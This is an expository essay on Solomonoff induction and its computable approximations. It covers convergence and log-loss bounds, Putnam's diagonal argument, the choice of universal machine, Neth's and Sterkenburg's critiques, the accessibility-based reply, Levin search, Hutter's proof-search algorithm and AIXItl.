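# Approximating Solomonoff induction in practice, and whether the research is worth doing

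## What Solomonoff induction computes

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical procedure for predicting what comes next in a sequence of data. It averages the predictions of every computer program that could have produced the data so far, giving shorter programs more weight. It has attracted attention mostly because of a theorem that if some computable process generates the data, the procedure's total prediction error stays below a fixed limit, however long the sequence runs. No computer can carry out the procedure, so people have spent decades looking for approximations.

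Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician and AI researcher, first described his results at a Caltech conference in 1960, according to History of Information's *Solomonoff Begins Algorithmic Information Theory*, and published them in two parts in 1964. In the abstract of the first part, *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) wrote, "Few rigorous results are presented." Leonid Levin, a student of the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, worked out the rigorous formal framework in 1970 and 1971, according to *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026). Solomonoff proved the convergence theorem in 1978. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended the theory from prediction to action in a 2000 paper and a 2005 book.

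### The prediction problem

Bits arrive one at a time. After each one, a predictor assigns probabilities to the next bit being 0 or 1. Restricting the problem to bits loses little, since text, images and instrument readings can all be encoded as bits.

The environment is the process that generates the sequence. Formally, it is a rule that turns the history so far into probabilities for the next symbol. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives two simple examples. A fair coin assigns probability one half to heads regardless of earlier flips. A deck of cards in a known order assigns probability 1 to a single card at each draw and 0 to the rest. Anyone who knew the environment could get the right predictions directly from its rule.

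Usually nobody knows the true environment. A Bayesian predictor lists the environments that might be the true one and gives each a prior weight. When a symbol arrives, the predictor multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment gave the symbol, then rescales the weights to add up to one. Its prediction is the weighted average of the environments' predictions, which is called a Bayesian mixture. This definition does not specify which environments to list or what prior weights to give them.

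Those choices can determine whether evidence can ever confirm a hypothesis. In the eighteenth century Pierre-Simon Laplace considered a process with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and treated every value of that chance as equally likely. It follows that after s successes in n trials, the probability of another success is (s+1)/(n+2). This rule gives sensible numbers, but Rathmanner and Hutter point out that Laplace's prior spreads its weight over a continuum, so any single value gets a weight of exactly zero, which no amount of evidence can raise. After a million black ravens and no others, the hypothesis that all ravens are black still has probability zero. One can fix this by putting half the prior weight on "always black", and then 100 black ravens bring the hypothesis to about 99%. But there is no clear reason to favour that value over "exactly half" or 1/π. Solomonoff's prior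 covers all such cases because it gives some weight to every hypothesis that a computer program can express.

### Programs as hypotheses

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols on a tape. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine when given the right program. Solomonoff induction normally uses a variant that reads its program from a one-way input tape, does its working on a second tape, and writes its results to a third, where it cannot erase them. The output may go on forever, so a short program can describe an endless sequence.

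Once the machine is fixed, we can measure how complicated a string x is by its Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A million zeros have low complexity because a program can print them using a loop and the number one million, which takes about 20 bits to write down. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity near one million. There are fewer than 2^(n-10) programs shorter than n-10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of the 2^n strings of length n can have a description that saves more than ten bits. Similarly, the complexity K(μ) of an environment μ is the length of the shortest program that computes it.

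The universal prior M turns program length into probability:

M(x) = the sum of 2^-length(p) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

M(x) is also the probability that the machine's output starts with x when its input tape is filled with fair coin flips. A particular program of L bits appears at the start of the tape with probability 2^-L. The sum counts only minimal programs, leaving out any program that merely adds unread bits to one already counted. A string can have a high value because one short program produces it or because a great many longer ones do.

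If x is the data so far and a is a possible next bit, the probability that a comes next is M(xa)/M(x). Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning Universal Predictors* that this is ordinary Bayesian updating over programs. Each program either reproduces the data or fails to, so updating removes the programs that fail and rescales the weights of the others.

Suppose the data so far is 01010101, and pretend that only two programs produce it. One is 10 bits long and prints 01 over and over, so it predicts 0 next. The other is 14 bits long and prints 01 four times and then only 1s, so it predicts 1. Their weights are 2^-10 and 2^-14, a ratio of 16 to 1, so the probability of 0 is 16/17, or about 94%, and the probability of 1 is 1/17. The next bit permanently eliminates whichever program predicted it wrongly, regardless of that program's weight.

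The program lengths in this example are invented. Real lengths depend on the machine, and an odd enough machine could make the second program the shorter one. The real sum also has infinitely many terms, including programs that store the eight bits literally and follow them with any continuation, so M never assigns probability 1 to either value of the next bit.

Some programs print x and then stop, or run forever without printing anything else. They count towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1), so the two predictions add up to slightly less than one. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* corrects this by dividing each prediction by the sum of the two.

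A sum over deterministic programs can model randomness because the programs can read random bits from the input tape. For example, a short program of c bits can copy the rest of the tape to the output. Followed by any n bits, it prints those n bits, so it contributes 2^-(c+n) to every string of length n, which is the fair coin's probability multiplied by 2^-c. Other random processes can be modelled in a similar way, with a short description of the process followed by random bits that drive it. Up to a constant factor, M is therefore a Bayesian mixture over a class that includes every computable environment, with each environment ν weighted by 2^-K(ν), as *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* sets out.

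### How much error the predictor can make

Suppose that the true environment μ is computable. At each step, take the gap between the probability that M gives to 0 and the true probability, and square it. Do the same for 1, and add the two squares. Average this over the histories that μ might produce, then add up the results over every step, forever. Solomonoff's convergence bound is:

total expected squared error ≤ K(μ) · ln 2, plus a constant that depends only on the machine.

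Grau-Moya and colleagues use this convention and leave out the constant. Hutter counts the gap for only one of the two symbols, so his bound is half as large. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, write the bound as O(K(μ)), which means "at most some constant times K(μ)".

The right-hand side does not depend on the length of the sequence. Since ln 2 is about 0.693, the total error for an environment with a 1,000-bit description is at most about 693, ignoring the machine's constant. Over a million predictions, the average error is below 0.0007. Because the total error stays finite even over an infinite sequence, the error per prediction must shrink towards zero, so the predictions converge on the true probabilities.

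The proof is short.

1. M is a sum of non-negative terms, and one of those terms belongs to μ. So for every string x, M(x) is at least 2^-K(μ) · μ(x), up to a constant factor. This property is called dominance.
2. Rearrange and take logarithms. The base-2 logarithm of μ(x)/M(x) is at most K(μ) plus a constant, for strings of any length.
3. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its successive symbols, so the logarithm splits into one term per step. Averaged over the true environment, each term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The divergences for all the steps therefore add up to at most K(μ) plus a constant.
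4. At each step, the squared error is at most ln 2 times the divergence in bits. Adding up the steps gives the bound.

Any Bayesian mixture that gives the true environment a weight of w has a similar guarantee, with log2(1/w) in place of K(μ). M is special because its list includes every computable environment, so the guarantee covers all of them.

The argument is even simpler when the environment is deterministic. Suppose the predictor always guesses the bit it finds more likely. If it guesses wrong, the correct bit had a probability of at most one half, so the value of M on the true sequence at least halves. If an N-bit program generates the sequence, M can never fall below 2^-N, so it can halve only about N times, and the predictor can make only about N mistakes. Grau-Moya and colleagues describe this as making fewer than N errors and then predicting "perfectly". That is slightly generous,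 because the bound limits how many mistakes there are but not when they occur. For example, a very short program can print a billion zeros and then switch to ones, and the predictor will almost certainly get the switch wrong after a long run of correct predictions.

In a random environment, even a predictor that knows the true probabilities will sometimes guess wrong. Hutter noticed that the squared-error bound doesn't determine how many more wrong guesses Solomonoff induction makes than this informed predictor. At step n, the informed predictor's chance of error could shrink like 1/n² while Solomonoff's shrinks like 1/n. The first adds up to a finite expected number of errors and the second to an infinite one, yet the squared-error bound permits both. For predictors that guess at random in proportion to their probabilities, Hutter proved that if the informed predictor expects E errors, Solomonoff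 induction expects at most H + √(2EH) more, where H is at most K(μ) · ln 2 plus a constant. For an environment of 100 bits, again ignoring the constant, that allows up to about 1,250 extra errors when the informed predictor expects 10,000, and about 11,800 when it expects a million. Relative to the informed predictor's errors, the limit falls from about 12% to about 1%.

All of this makes the substantive assumption that the environment is computable. Sterkenburg observes that calling Solomonoff induction universal commits one to the view that nature produces only computable sequences, which is hard to evaluate. A different guarantee avoids the assumption but requires scoring predictions differently.

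### Log loss and compression

The log loss of a prediction is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to what happened. In the example above, a 0 would give a loss of log2(17/16), or about 0.09 bits, while a 1 would give a loss of log2(17), or about 4.1 bits. An even-odds guess always has a loss of one bit, and the loss is infinite when something happens that was given zero probability.

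The probabilities a predictor gives to successive symbols multiply to give the probability of the whole sequence, so its log losses sum to minus the logarithm of that probability. A low total loss therefore means that the predictor gave the whole sequence a high probability in advance.

The same number is the size of a file compressed by arithmetic coding, a technique that *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) describes step by step. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into pieces whose widths match the predicted probabilities of the next symbol. It keeps the piece for the symbol that occurs, then divides that piece in the same way for the symbol after it. A sequence to which the predictor gave probability P ends up as an interval of width P, and a number inside that interval takes about -log2(P) bits to write down.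 A decoder with a copy of the predictor can repeat the divisions and recover every symbol.

A better predictor makes smaller files. Delétang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that training a language model to minimise log loss trains it to compress. The model's average loss shows how well it compresses, without anyone having to run the encoder. If the raw data takes 16 bits per symbol and the average loss is 8 bits, arithmetic coding will roughly halve the file. A compressor can also be used to predict, since it implicitly predicts whichever continuation adds least to the length of the file. Delétang and colleagues use ordinary compressors to generate data in this way.

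Compression also explains why K(μ) appears in the convergence bound. Someone who knows the true environment μ can build the best possible code for its output. The divergence in the proof is the number of extra bits a file needs when the code comes from M instead, and the third step of the proof limits these extra bits to K(μ) plus a constant over the entire sequence. Writing a description of μ at the top of the file and then using the ideal code would add roughly the same number of bits.

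Log loss also gives a guarantee that doesn't require a computable environment. Sterkenburg proves that on any sequence, a Bayesian mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any predictor in its pool by at most log2(1/w), where w is the predictor's starting weight. This bound holds for each sequence rather than on average, regardless of where the data came from. Applied to M, it means that no computable predictor can ever beat Solomonoff induction by more than about the predictor's own length in bits. The result is weaker in one respect, because Solomonoff induction may do badly on a sequence if every computable predictor does.

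### AIXI

Hutter extended Solomonoff induction from prediction to action in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, which introduced an agent, now known as AIXI, that uses the universal prior to choose actions. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. Its hypotheses are programs that take its actions as input and return observations and rewards, weighted by length as before. AIXI discards the programs that conflict with its history, uses the rest to calculate the expected total reward of each possible course of action, and takes the first step of the best one. If the environment were known, this would be standard decision theory; Hutter replaced the unknown true distribution with the universal prior. Solomonoff induction's guarantees carry over less neatly to AIXI because the agent's actions affect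 what it observes, and for sequence prediction with AIXI, Hutter could prove only a weak error bound in a very limited setting. He later described AIXI, in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), as "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm".

No computer can evaluate the sum that defines M, because some programs run forever without printing x, and no general method can distinguish them from slow ones. A program that has printed nothing for a billion steps might print x on the next step, and if the program is short, that would change the sum a lot.

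## What it means to approximate something uncomputable

The obvious remedy is to truncate the sum by running every program up to some length for a fixed number of steps and counting only those that have printed x by then. The resulting predictor is computable, and raising the limits brings its sum closer to M. But a 1963 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam implies that no such predictor, however high its limits, keeps the guarantee that made Solomonoff induction attractive.

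### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam was attacking Rudolf Carnap's attempt to create a formal logic of induction. As Sterkenburg reconstructs the argument, Putnam thought that a rule for induction should eventually detect every computable pattern, and that a computer should be able to follow it. He then proved that no rule can meet both conditions.

Take any computable predictor p, and build a sequence like this.

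1. Compute the probability that p gives to the first bit being 1.
2. Write down whichever bit p considers less likely. If the two are tied, write 0.
3. Feed p the sequence so far, compute its prediction for the next bit, and again write down the less likely one.
4. Repeat forever.

These steps form a program made of p's own code plus a few extra lines, so the sequence is computable. But p never gives the actual next bit a probability above one half. Its log loss is therefore at least one bit per step, so it never does better than coin flipping on a sequence that a slightly longer program predicts perfectly.

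Take Laplace's rule, which gives 1 a probability of (s+1)/(n+2) after s 1s in n trials. Before any data this is one half, so we write 0. The probability falls to one third, so we write 1. It is then one half again, so we write 0, and then two fifths, so we write 1. The sequence continues as 01010101... Laplace's rule can never learn to alternate, because it counts the 1s but ignores their order.

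Adding a predictor's diagonal sequence to its list of hypotheses is an easy patch, but the patched predictor is still computable, so it has a new diagonal sequence.

M also has a diagonal sequence, and predicts it just as badly. M's guarantee still holds because the convergence theorem covers only computable environments, and no program can generate that sequence. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses the same construction to prove that M is uncomputable. If a computer could calculate M's predictions, the diagonal sequence would be computable, and dominance would keep the probability M assigns to it above some fixed positive number. But each step of the construction at least halves that probability, so it falls towards zero.

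Every computable approximation fails on some computable sequence. However, the log-loss bound for mixtures still holds for a smaller pool of predictors, so a time-limited mixture can compete with every predictor within its limits.

### Grades of uncomputability

Leike and Hutter also worked out how uncomputable the various parts of Solomonoff induction are. They used the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how much help a computer would need from an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever halt.

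M(x) itself ranks fairly low in the hierarchy of uncomputable quantities. We can approximate it by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^-length(p) to a running total each time a program p finishes printing x. The total never decreases and converges to M(x), so a later total is always at least as accurate as an earlier one, although we never find out how much is still missing. Mathematicians call a quantity like this lower semicomputable.

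Predictions are harder to approximate because M(xa)/M(x) is a ratio of two totals. The estimate of each total can only rise as more programs are found, but the ratio can move in either direction. Suppose that after a minute the programs found so far give x0 a total weight of 4 units and x1 a weight of 1 unit. Ignoring programs that stop after printing x, the estimated probability of 0 is 80%. After an hour, a short program that had seemed stuck prints x1 and adds 16 units, so the estimate drops to 4/21, or 19%. A day later, an even shorter program prints x0 and adds 32 units, so the estimate rises to 36/53, or 68%. If no other program adds significant weight, 68% is about right, and the estimate after an hour was much worse than the estimate after a minute.

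The predictions are therefore only limit-computable, meaning that the estimates eventually settle on the right value, but we can't tell when they have. Leike and Hutter write that a preliminary answer will be close to correct if the program has run long enough, "which we do not know".

Leike and Hutter proved that no method can approach the predictions from below, and Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof. If such a method existed, then whenever its estimate for "the next bit is 1" passed one half, the true value would have to be above one half too. A program could use the method to write 1s until the estimate passes one half, then write a 0, and repeat. The estimate would pass one half each time, because a sequence that continued with 1s forever would be computable and M would converge on it. The sequence the program writes is also computable, so M should converge on it as well. But M gives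 1 a probability above one half just before each of the infinitely many 0s, which is a contradiction.

AIXI is harder still. Leike and Hutter proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that AIXI is not even limit-computable, so no ordinary computation can converge on its choices. They also found a limit-computable version that is only ε-optimal, meaning its expected reward is within a chosen margin ε of the best possible. Both results also appear in their longer journal article, *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (2018).

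A margin helps, for example, when two actions have equal value. The order of their estimated values may keep changing as the estimates converge, so a rule that always picks the action with the higher estimate might never settle on one. A rule that switches only when the other action looks better by at least half the margin will eventually settle. But finding an ε-optimal policy is still undecidable, meaning no algorithm can always produce one and then stop.

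Leike and Hutter take limit-computability as the minimum for any ideal, because they consider an ideal useless if we can't approach it with an ordinary computer. That seems a reasonable minimum, but someone who needs a prediction by noon still has to stop the computation at some point and use the current estimate. Sterkenburg points out that the user can't follow an uncomputable rule for when to stop, and that a computable rule and the computation together make a computable predictor, to which Putnam's argument applies.

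Widening the definition of a predictor to include all limit-computable ones doesn't give us a universal predictor within that class either. Sterkenburg shows that Putnam's construction also works at that level, with the help of the halting device, and at every level above it.

### The choice of machine

Both M and K depend on which universal machine we use, and the usual reassurance about this is the invariance theorem. Let U and V be two universal machines. U can run any program written for V if we put an interpreter in front of it. If the interpreter is c bits long, then for every string x,

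K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

The constant c depends on the two machines but not on x. The priors obey a matching inequality, M_U(x) ≥ 2^-c · M_V(x), up to a fixed factor that we can absorb into c. Taking logarithms shows that a predictor based on U can lose at most c more bits in total than one based on V, on any sequence.

If c is 1,000, the difference hardly matters over a billion bits, but the theorem is no help when there are only 500 bits to predict. Answering 50% every time loses exactly 500 bits on such a sequence, so a predictor can meet the bound of 1,000 extra bits and still do worse than coin flipping from start to finish.

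There is also no general limit on how big c can be. Sterkenburg observes that it matters whether we choose the machines or the data first. If we fix two machines and then let a sequence grow, the difference between its complexities on the two machines, divided by its length, shrinks to zero. But if we start with a particular sequence, the difference can be as large as we like, because we can always design a machine that prints that sequence from a one-bit command.

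*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) shows how this affects predictions. Suppose the data so far is ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, the switching program is shorter, so a predictor based on that machine may predict a 1 next. (The name comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue", a made-up colour that applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed.) In the earlier example with 01010101, swapping the lengths of the two programs would change a 94% probability of 0 to a 94% probability of 1. The theory doesn't define "natural", so it gives us no basis for rejecting the gruesome machine as unnatural.

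### Neth's dilemma

Critics of Solomonoff induction object that its prior depends on an arbitrary choice of machine and that nobody can compute it. Defenders usually answer that the choice of machine stops mattering with enough data, and that people can compute approximations to the prior. Neth accepts each answer for the sake of argument and shows that defenders can't rely on both at once.

The claim that data washes out differences between priors relies on a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. If two priors agree on which events have probability zero, and both update on the same growing sequence, then with probability 1 under either prior, their largest disagreement over all possible events shrinks to zero. Any two universal priors meet this condition once we rescale them into proper probabilities, because each is at least a constant fraction of the other.

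The theorem requires the priors to assign probability zero to the same events, and computable approximations need not do so. By Putnam's argument, every computable prior gives probability zero to its own diagonal sequence, but another computable prior can give that sequence a positive probability. The theorem does not apply to two such priors.

A crude example, adapted from one of Neth's, compares two priors. One treats every bit as a fair coin flip, so its diagonal sequence is all zeros. The other puts half its weight on "all zeros" and half on the fair coin. After twenty zeros, the mixed prior gives another zero a probability above 99.9999%, while the fair-coin prior still gives it 50%, and more zeros never narrow the gap.

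Neth also draws on a 2018 result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. If one prior assigns positive probability to something that another rules out, the first must also assign positive probability to the two polarising. Priors polarise when the largest difference between the probabilities they assign approaches 1, the maximum, as both are updated on the same evidence.

Neth concludes that defenders of Solomonoff induction have to choose between relying on convergence and relying on approximation. If they rely on convergence, they are defending something nobody can compute. If they rely on approximation instead, they have to explain why they chose one machine over another, since the effects of that choice might last forever. Even two ways of approximating the same prior on the same machine could differ permanently.

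One way to avoid this problem is to accept only approximations that agree about what is impossible. Neth replies that such approximations would all have to rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, and Solomonoff induction was meant to avoid assumptions of that sort. This is right about universality, though an engineer might not mind. If nobody will ever meet the excluded sequences, the loss is purely philosophical. Neth also proves only that agreement isn't guaranteed, not that any two sensible approximations will diverge.

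Neth also considers someone who says that the universal prior represents their real beliefs, and that the approximation is just a tool for working out what those beliefs are. If this were possible, it would escape the dilemma. But Neth finds it plausible that a physical agent can only represent and act on a computable prior, in which case it's unclear what adopting an uncomputable one would mean.

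### Does the ideal give a designer any guidance?

Solomonoff thought his prior could serve as a "gold standard" for real systems, even though nobody can compute it. On this view, a designer should approximate it as closely as resources allow. Sterkenburg argues that this advice is nearly empty.

According to the theory, the universal predictor is good because it converges on every computable environment. The proof requires only dominance, which any positive weights would give, so it doesn't depend on the preference for short programs. Sterkenburg has shown that the same family of priors can be written in other ways, for example by feeding the machine random bits from some process other than a fair coin, and that the link between high probability and short programs then disappears, although the predictor still converges.

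Putnam's argument then implies that anything a designer can build lacks this distinctive virtue. Getting close could still be worthwhile if "close" excluded some predictors, but Sterkenburg points out that for any computable predictor, we can choose a universal machine and a set of limits that make it count as an approximation. One way is to design a machine that reads the first bit of its program. If the bit is 1, the machine immediately generates data with the probabilities of the chosen predictor. If the bit is 0, it waits for a trillion trillion steps and then behaves like an ordinary universal machine. This machine is universal, but under any limit of less than a trillion trillion steps, it only produces data from the chosen predictor. By this standard, Laplace's rule is an approximation to Solomonoff induction, and so is a predictor that always answers 50%.

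The theory gives no reason to reject such a machine, even if nobody would choose it, because all universal machines have the same convergence guarantee. It also doesn't rank the finite approximations by how well they will do on the next thousand predictions, which is what a designer cares about. Reasons for choosing a particular machine, or a particular way of cutting off the search, have to come from somewhere else, and in Sterkenburg's view they are simply arguments for an inductive bias.

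The remaining advice is to include as many hypotheses as possible. Every computable predictor already favours simplicity in some sense, because it corresponds to some way of measuring description length under which the data it assigns high probability has short descriptions. A defender's further advice to weight hypotheses by simplicity therefore doesn't narrow the choice of predictor. Sterkenburg concludes that a designer would do better to ask which inductive bias a system has and where that bias is appropriate.

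The trick with the idle machine works only because we may choose the machine after seeing the predictor. A designer who chooses a small, ordinary programming language before looking at any data, and then raises the limits as hardware improves, is following a definite plan that could fail. For each program within the limits, the designer can also calculate how many bits of log loss including the others adds. A weaker form of Sterkenburg's point still holds, which is that the choice of language affects the predictions and the convergence theorem doesn't justify that choice.

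### The reply from information already at hand

Six months after Sterkenburg's paper, Ebtekar, Hutter (who introduced AIXI) and Sutherland (2026) offered a different justification for the universal prior in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. They concede that every learner needs an inductive bias, and that "simplicity" in the abstract can describe any preference.

It also argues that experience can't supply the bias. Suppose an unknown function takes a number from 0 to 18 and returns a number in the same range. We observe it return 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. The function f(x) = x fits, and predicts 0 for an input of 0. So does x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), calculated modulo 19, which predicts 9. In total, 19^16 functions fit the data, and one nineteenth of them give each possible answer for 0. We might prefer f(x) = x because functions of that kind have worked before,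 but whether they will keep working is another prediction problem, and the same counting applies to it.

Ebtekar and colleagues propose favouring predictors that are accessible to us, rather than predictors that are simple in some absolute sense. Accessibility depends on our "information vantage point", their term for everything we already have access to. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with a Unix shell and an internet connection can get it with a one-line command, whereas no short command will get them next year's sports results.

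The formal version gives the universal machine U an extra read-only tape, q, which holds all available information, such as a snapshot of the World Wide Web. Programs can read q without its contents adding to their length. The new prior, M^q, is the universal prior for this extended machine. A short program can now read a Python interpreter, some libraries and some datasets from q and use them to build a modern predictor.

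They then prove two theorems. Let p be the code of some rival predictor. Define the information that p has about the data x as the number of bits by which M^q's log loss on x would fall if p were available to it as well as q. The first theorem is that, for every rival and every sequence,

log loss of M^q − log loss of the rival ≤ the information that p has about x, plus a constant that depends only on U.

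A rival can have very long code without breaking this limit. If the code is mostly random digits that have nothing to do with x, it contains little information about x, and the rival can't win by much. A rival with next year's results in its code could win easily, but we would need to know those results to write it.

The second theorem makes this last remark precise. If a design process generates p using r bits of new code, everything in q, and any number of random coin flips, then the information p has about x is, on average, at most r bits plus a constant. The chance of exceeding this limit by 10 bits is below one in a thousand. Together, the theorems imply that a designer who adds little new code to what is already available is very unlikely to produce a predictor much better than M^q.

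Putnam's argument doesn't overturn this. There is a sequence on which M^q loses at least one bit per step, and a rival predictor that could generate the sequence would gain an unlimited number of bits over M^q. But generating the sequence requires waiting for extremely slow programs to finish. The longest-running five-state Turing machine that eventually halts takes 47,176,870 steps. At least one six-state machine runs for more than 2↑↑↑5 steps before halting. That number is a tower of 2s, each the exponent of the one below, whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. The longest running time among machines that halt grows faster than any computable function of the number of states. Ebtekar and colleagues show that such a rival must wait for times on this scale before it can gain a substantial number of bits over M^q.

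This is a good reason to want the universal prior. Unlike the convergence theorem, which needs a computable environment, the new theorems assume nothing about the data. They do assume that designers are physical processes a computer could simulate, but that seems much easier to accept.

The answer to the choice-of-machine problem is less complete. If we have access to a better programming language, its interpreter is somewhere in q, and using it adds only the length of a pointer to a program. A gruesome machine built around next year's data isn't a problem, because we don't have access to it. But two people with different information will have different priors, and may make different predictions from the same data. The way q is organised matters too. Ebtekar and colleagues note that a library containing every possible book is useless, because directions to a particular book would be as complex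 as its text, unless the library keeps that book somewhere easy to describe, such as *Hamlet* on an altar. The resulting prior depends on the observer, so it isn't the objective starting point that some of Solomonoff's defenders wanted.

Predictions also depend on whether past data goes onto the tape or into the history. If a million zeros are in the history, M^q gives a probability near 1 that the next bit is 0. If they are on the tape, the next bit counts as the start of a new task, and the probability of a 1 never falls below a fixed positive level, however many zeros there are. Starting afresh for each task gives a separate guarantee for every task, but it multiplies the bound on total loss by the number of tasks.

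The theorems also apply only to log loss, as the paper acknowledges, and many real decisions are more like committing to one answer than assigning probabilities. Suppose a predictor has to guess 0 or 1 each time and we count its mistakes. There is a sequence on which M^q gets every bit wrong, while either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time. Both of those predictors are trivially simple, so no bound like the first theorem can hold for this kind of scoring. Ebtekar and colleagues think a different bound may be possible, but they haven't proved one.

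Neth's dilemma mostly still holds. Answering the objection about machines no longer requires convergence, which is an improvement. But M^q is uncomputable, as Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge, and two computable approximations to it may still disagree forever.

The reply offers only a little help with Sterkenburg's main question of what a designer should do. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest using M^q as a benchmark. For example, an image classifier might tell water birds from land birds by looking for water in the background. If M^q would make the same mistake with the same training data, the fault lies in the data and a better algorithm won't fix it. This is a useful way to frame the problem, but nobody can run M^q, so the designer has to guess what it would do.

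The theorems also compare buildable predictors only with M^q, not with each other. Suppose a designer is choosing between two language models that anyone can download. Both have short descriptions relative to q, so M^q would give both a decent weight and then shift weight toward whichever predicted the data better. A designer could do that without the theory. It would help to know which computable methods come close to M^q's performance with a realistic amount of computation, but the theorems can't show this because they ignore running time. Whether trained neural networks have anything like the right bias is an empirical question.

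Ebtekar and colleagues leave time-limited versions of accessibility to future work, but they mention one computable stand-in for M^q. It runs all programs in parallel and gives less time to longer ones. It can compete with any predictor that is both short and fast, though its running time grows exponentially with the length of that predictor's code.

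## Searching through programs under a time limit

The idea of running all programs at once and giving longer ones less time comes from a search procedure that Levin published in 1973. He meant it for problems whose answers are easy to check, and it doesn't make predictions. But it shows how much computing time a search through all programs takes, and several computable methods related to Solomonoff induction divide their time the same way.

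### Levin search

Levin search inverts functions. Given a function g and a value x, it looks for some y such that g(y) = x. In factoring, for example, g multiplies two whole numbers greater than 1, and x is the number to factor. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a version that works in phases.

1. In phase i, run every program of at most i bits. A program of L bits gets 2^(i-L) steps.
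2. Whenever a program outputs a candidate y, compute g(y) and compare it with x. The time this takes comes out of the program's share.
3. If a candidate passes, stop. Otherwise begin phase i+1, in which every program gets twice as many steps.

In phase 13, for example, a 10-bit program gets 8 steps and a 13-bit program gets one.

Suppose a program of L bits solves the problem in t steps, including the check. It succeeds in the first phase that gives it at least t steps, which is the first phase i where 2^i is at least 2^L · t. If no program is the beginning of another, the shares 2^-L add up to at most one, so phase i takes at most 2^i steps in total. Each phase is allowed twice as many steps as the one before, so repeating the earlier phases only about doubles the total. The whole search therefore takes at most about four times 2^L · t steps. This holds for every program that solves the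 problem, so the one with the smallest 2^L · t sets the limit, and nobody has to know in advance which one that is.

People use the same method on a small scale. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* gives the example of a designer who can't tell which of two search methods will suit a problem. Running both side by side takes at most twice as long as running the better one. When Levin search runs all programs this way, the factor of 2 becomes 2^L. This factor doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so Levin search has the best possible order of growth.

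The table shows what the factor means for a program that takes 1,000 steps to run and check. The largest supercomputers run at roughly 10^18 steps per second.

| Length of the solving program | Slowdown factor | At 10^9 steps per second | At 10^18 steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 million | 1 second | 1 nanosecond |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 13 days | 1 millisecond |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10^30 | 4 × 10^16 years | 40 million years |

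A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of ordinary text. Most useful programs are much longer, although a language with the right commands built in can make a particular program very short.

The check is essential because almost all the programs output nonsense. In sequence prediction, we can easily check that a program prints the data so far, but not that it will get the next bit right. Levin search can find a short and fast program that fits the past, but we then need some other reason to trust its prediction.

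### Replacing the check with a proof

For some tasks, there is no fast way to check an answer. Hutter's example is multiplying two large matrices, or grids of numbers. He knew of no way to check the product faster than the best methods could compute it. His 2002 algorithm avoids the need for a fast check by searching for proofs. It starts from any correct method, however slow, and runs three processes in parallel.

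- With 10% of the time, it goes through all possible proofs in a formal system. Whenever a proof establishes that some program p always gives the same answer as the original method, and does so within a time limit t_p, it adds p and t_p to a list.
- With another 10%, it calculates what the time limits on the list come to for the particular input x, sharing out the time as in Levin search.
- With the remaining 80%, it runs whichever program has the lowest limit so far. It restarts after 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on, switching to a better program if one has turned up.

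Hutter proved that for every program p with such a proof,

total time ≤ 5 · t_p(x) + d_p · (time needed to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p,

where d_p and c_p don't depend on x. Time limits are usually quick to calculate, so on large enough inputs the algorithm is at most about five times slower than the fastest program that anyone could prove correct. The standard way of multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ steps, and there are known methods that take some multiple of n^2.81. If there is an undiscovered method that provably takes some multiple of n² log n, this algorithm already matches it to within a factor of five plus a constant.

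The constant c_p makes the algorithm useless. It is at least 40 · 2^(P+1), where P is the length in bits of the shortest proof about p, because the algorithm has to go through all the shorter proofs first. A proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, makes c_p larger than 10^300 steps. The standard method would finish with any matrices that fit in the observable universe long before that. The algorithm starts by running the original method, so anyone who used it would get the original method at as little as a fifth of its normal speed. Hutter admits that the constants are "tremendous".

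In 2000, Hutter had already used a search over proofs to produce a computable version of AIXI, now known as AIXItl. It takes t·2^l steps per cycle, where l is a limit on the length of the programs it considers. Ideally it would take only t steps per cycle and do at least as well as any other agent that takes that many.

AIXItl chooses among all programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of how much reward it will earn. A program could get its action chosen just by giving a high estimate, so AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a chosen length and keeps only the programs proven never to overestimate. In every cycle it then runs the remaining programs and takes the action with the highest estimate. AIXItl is at least as good, by Hutter's measure of intelligence, as any agent within the same limits that has a short enough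 proof that it never overestimates.

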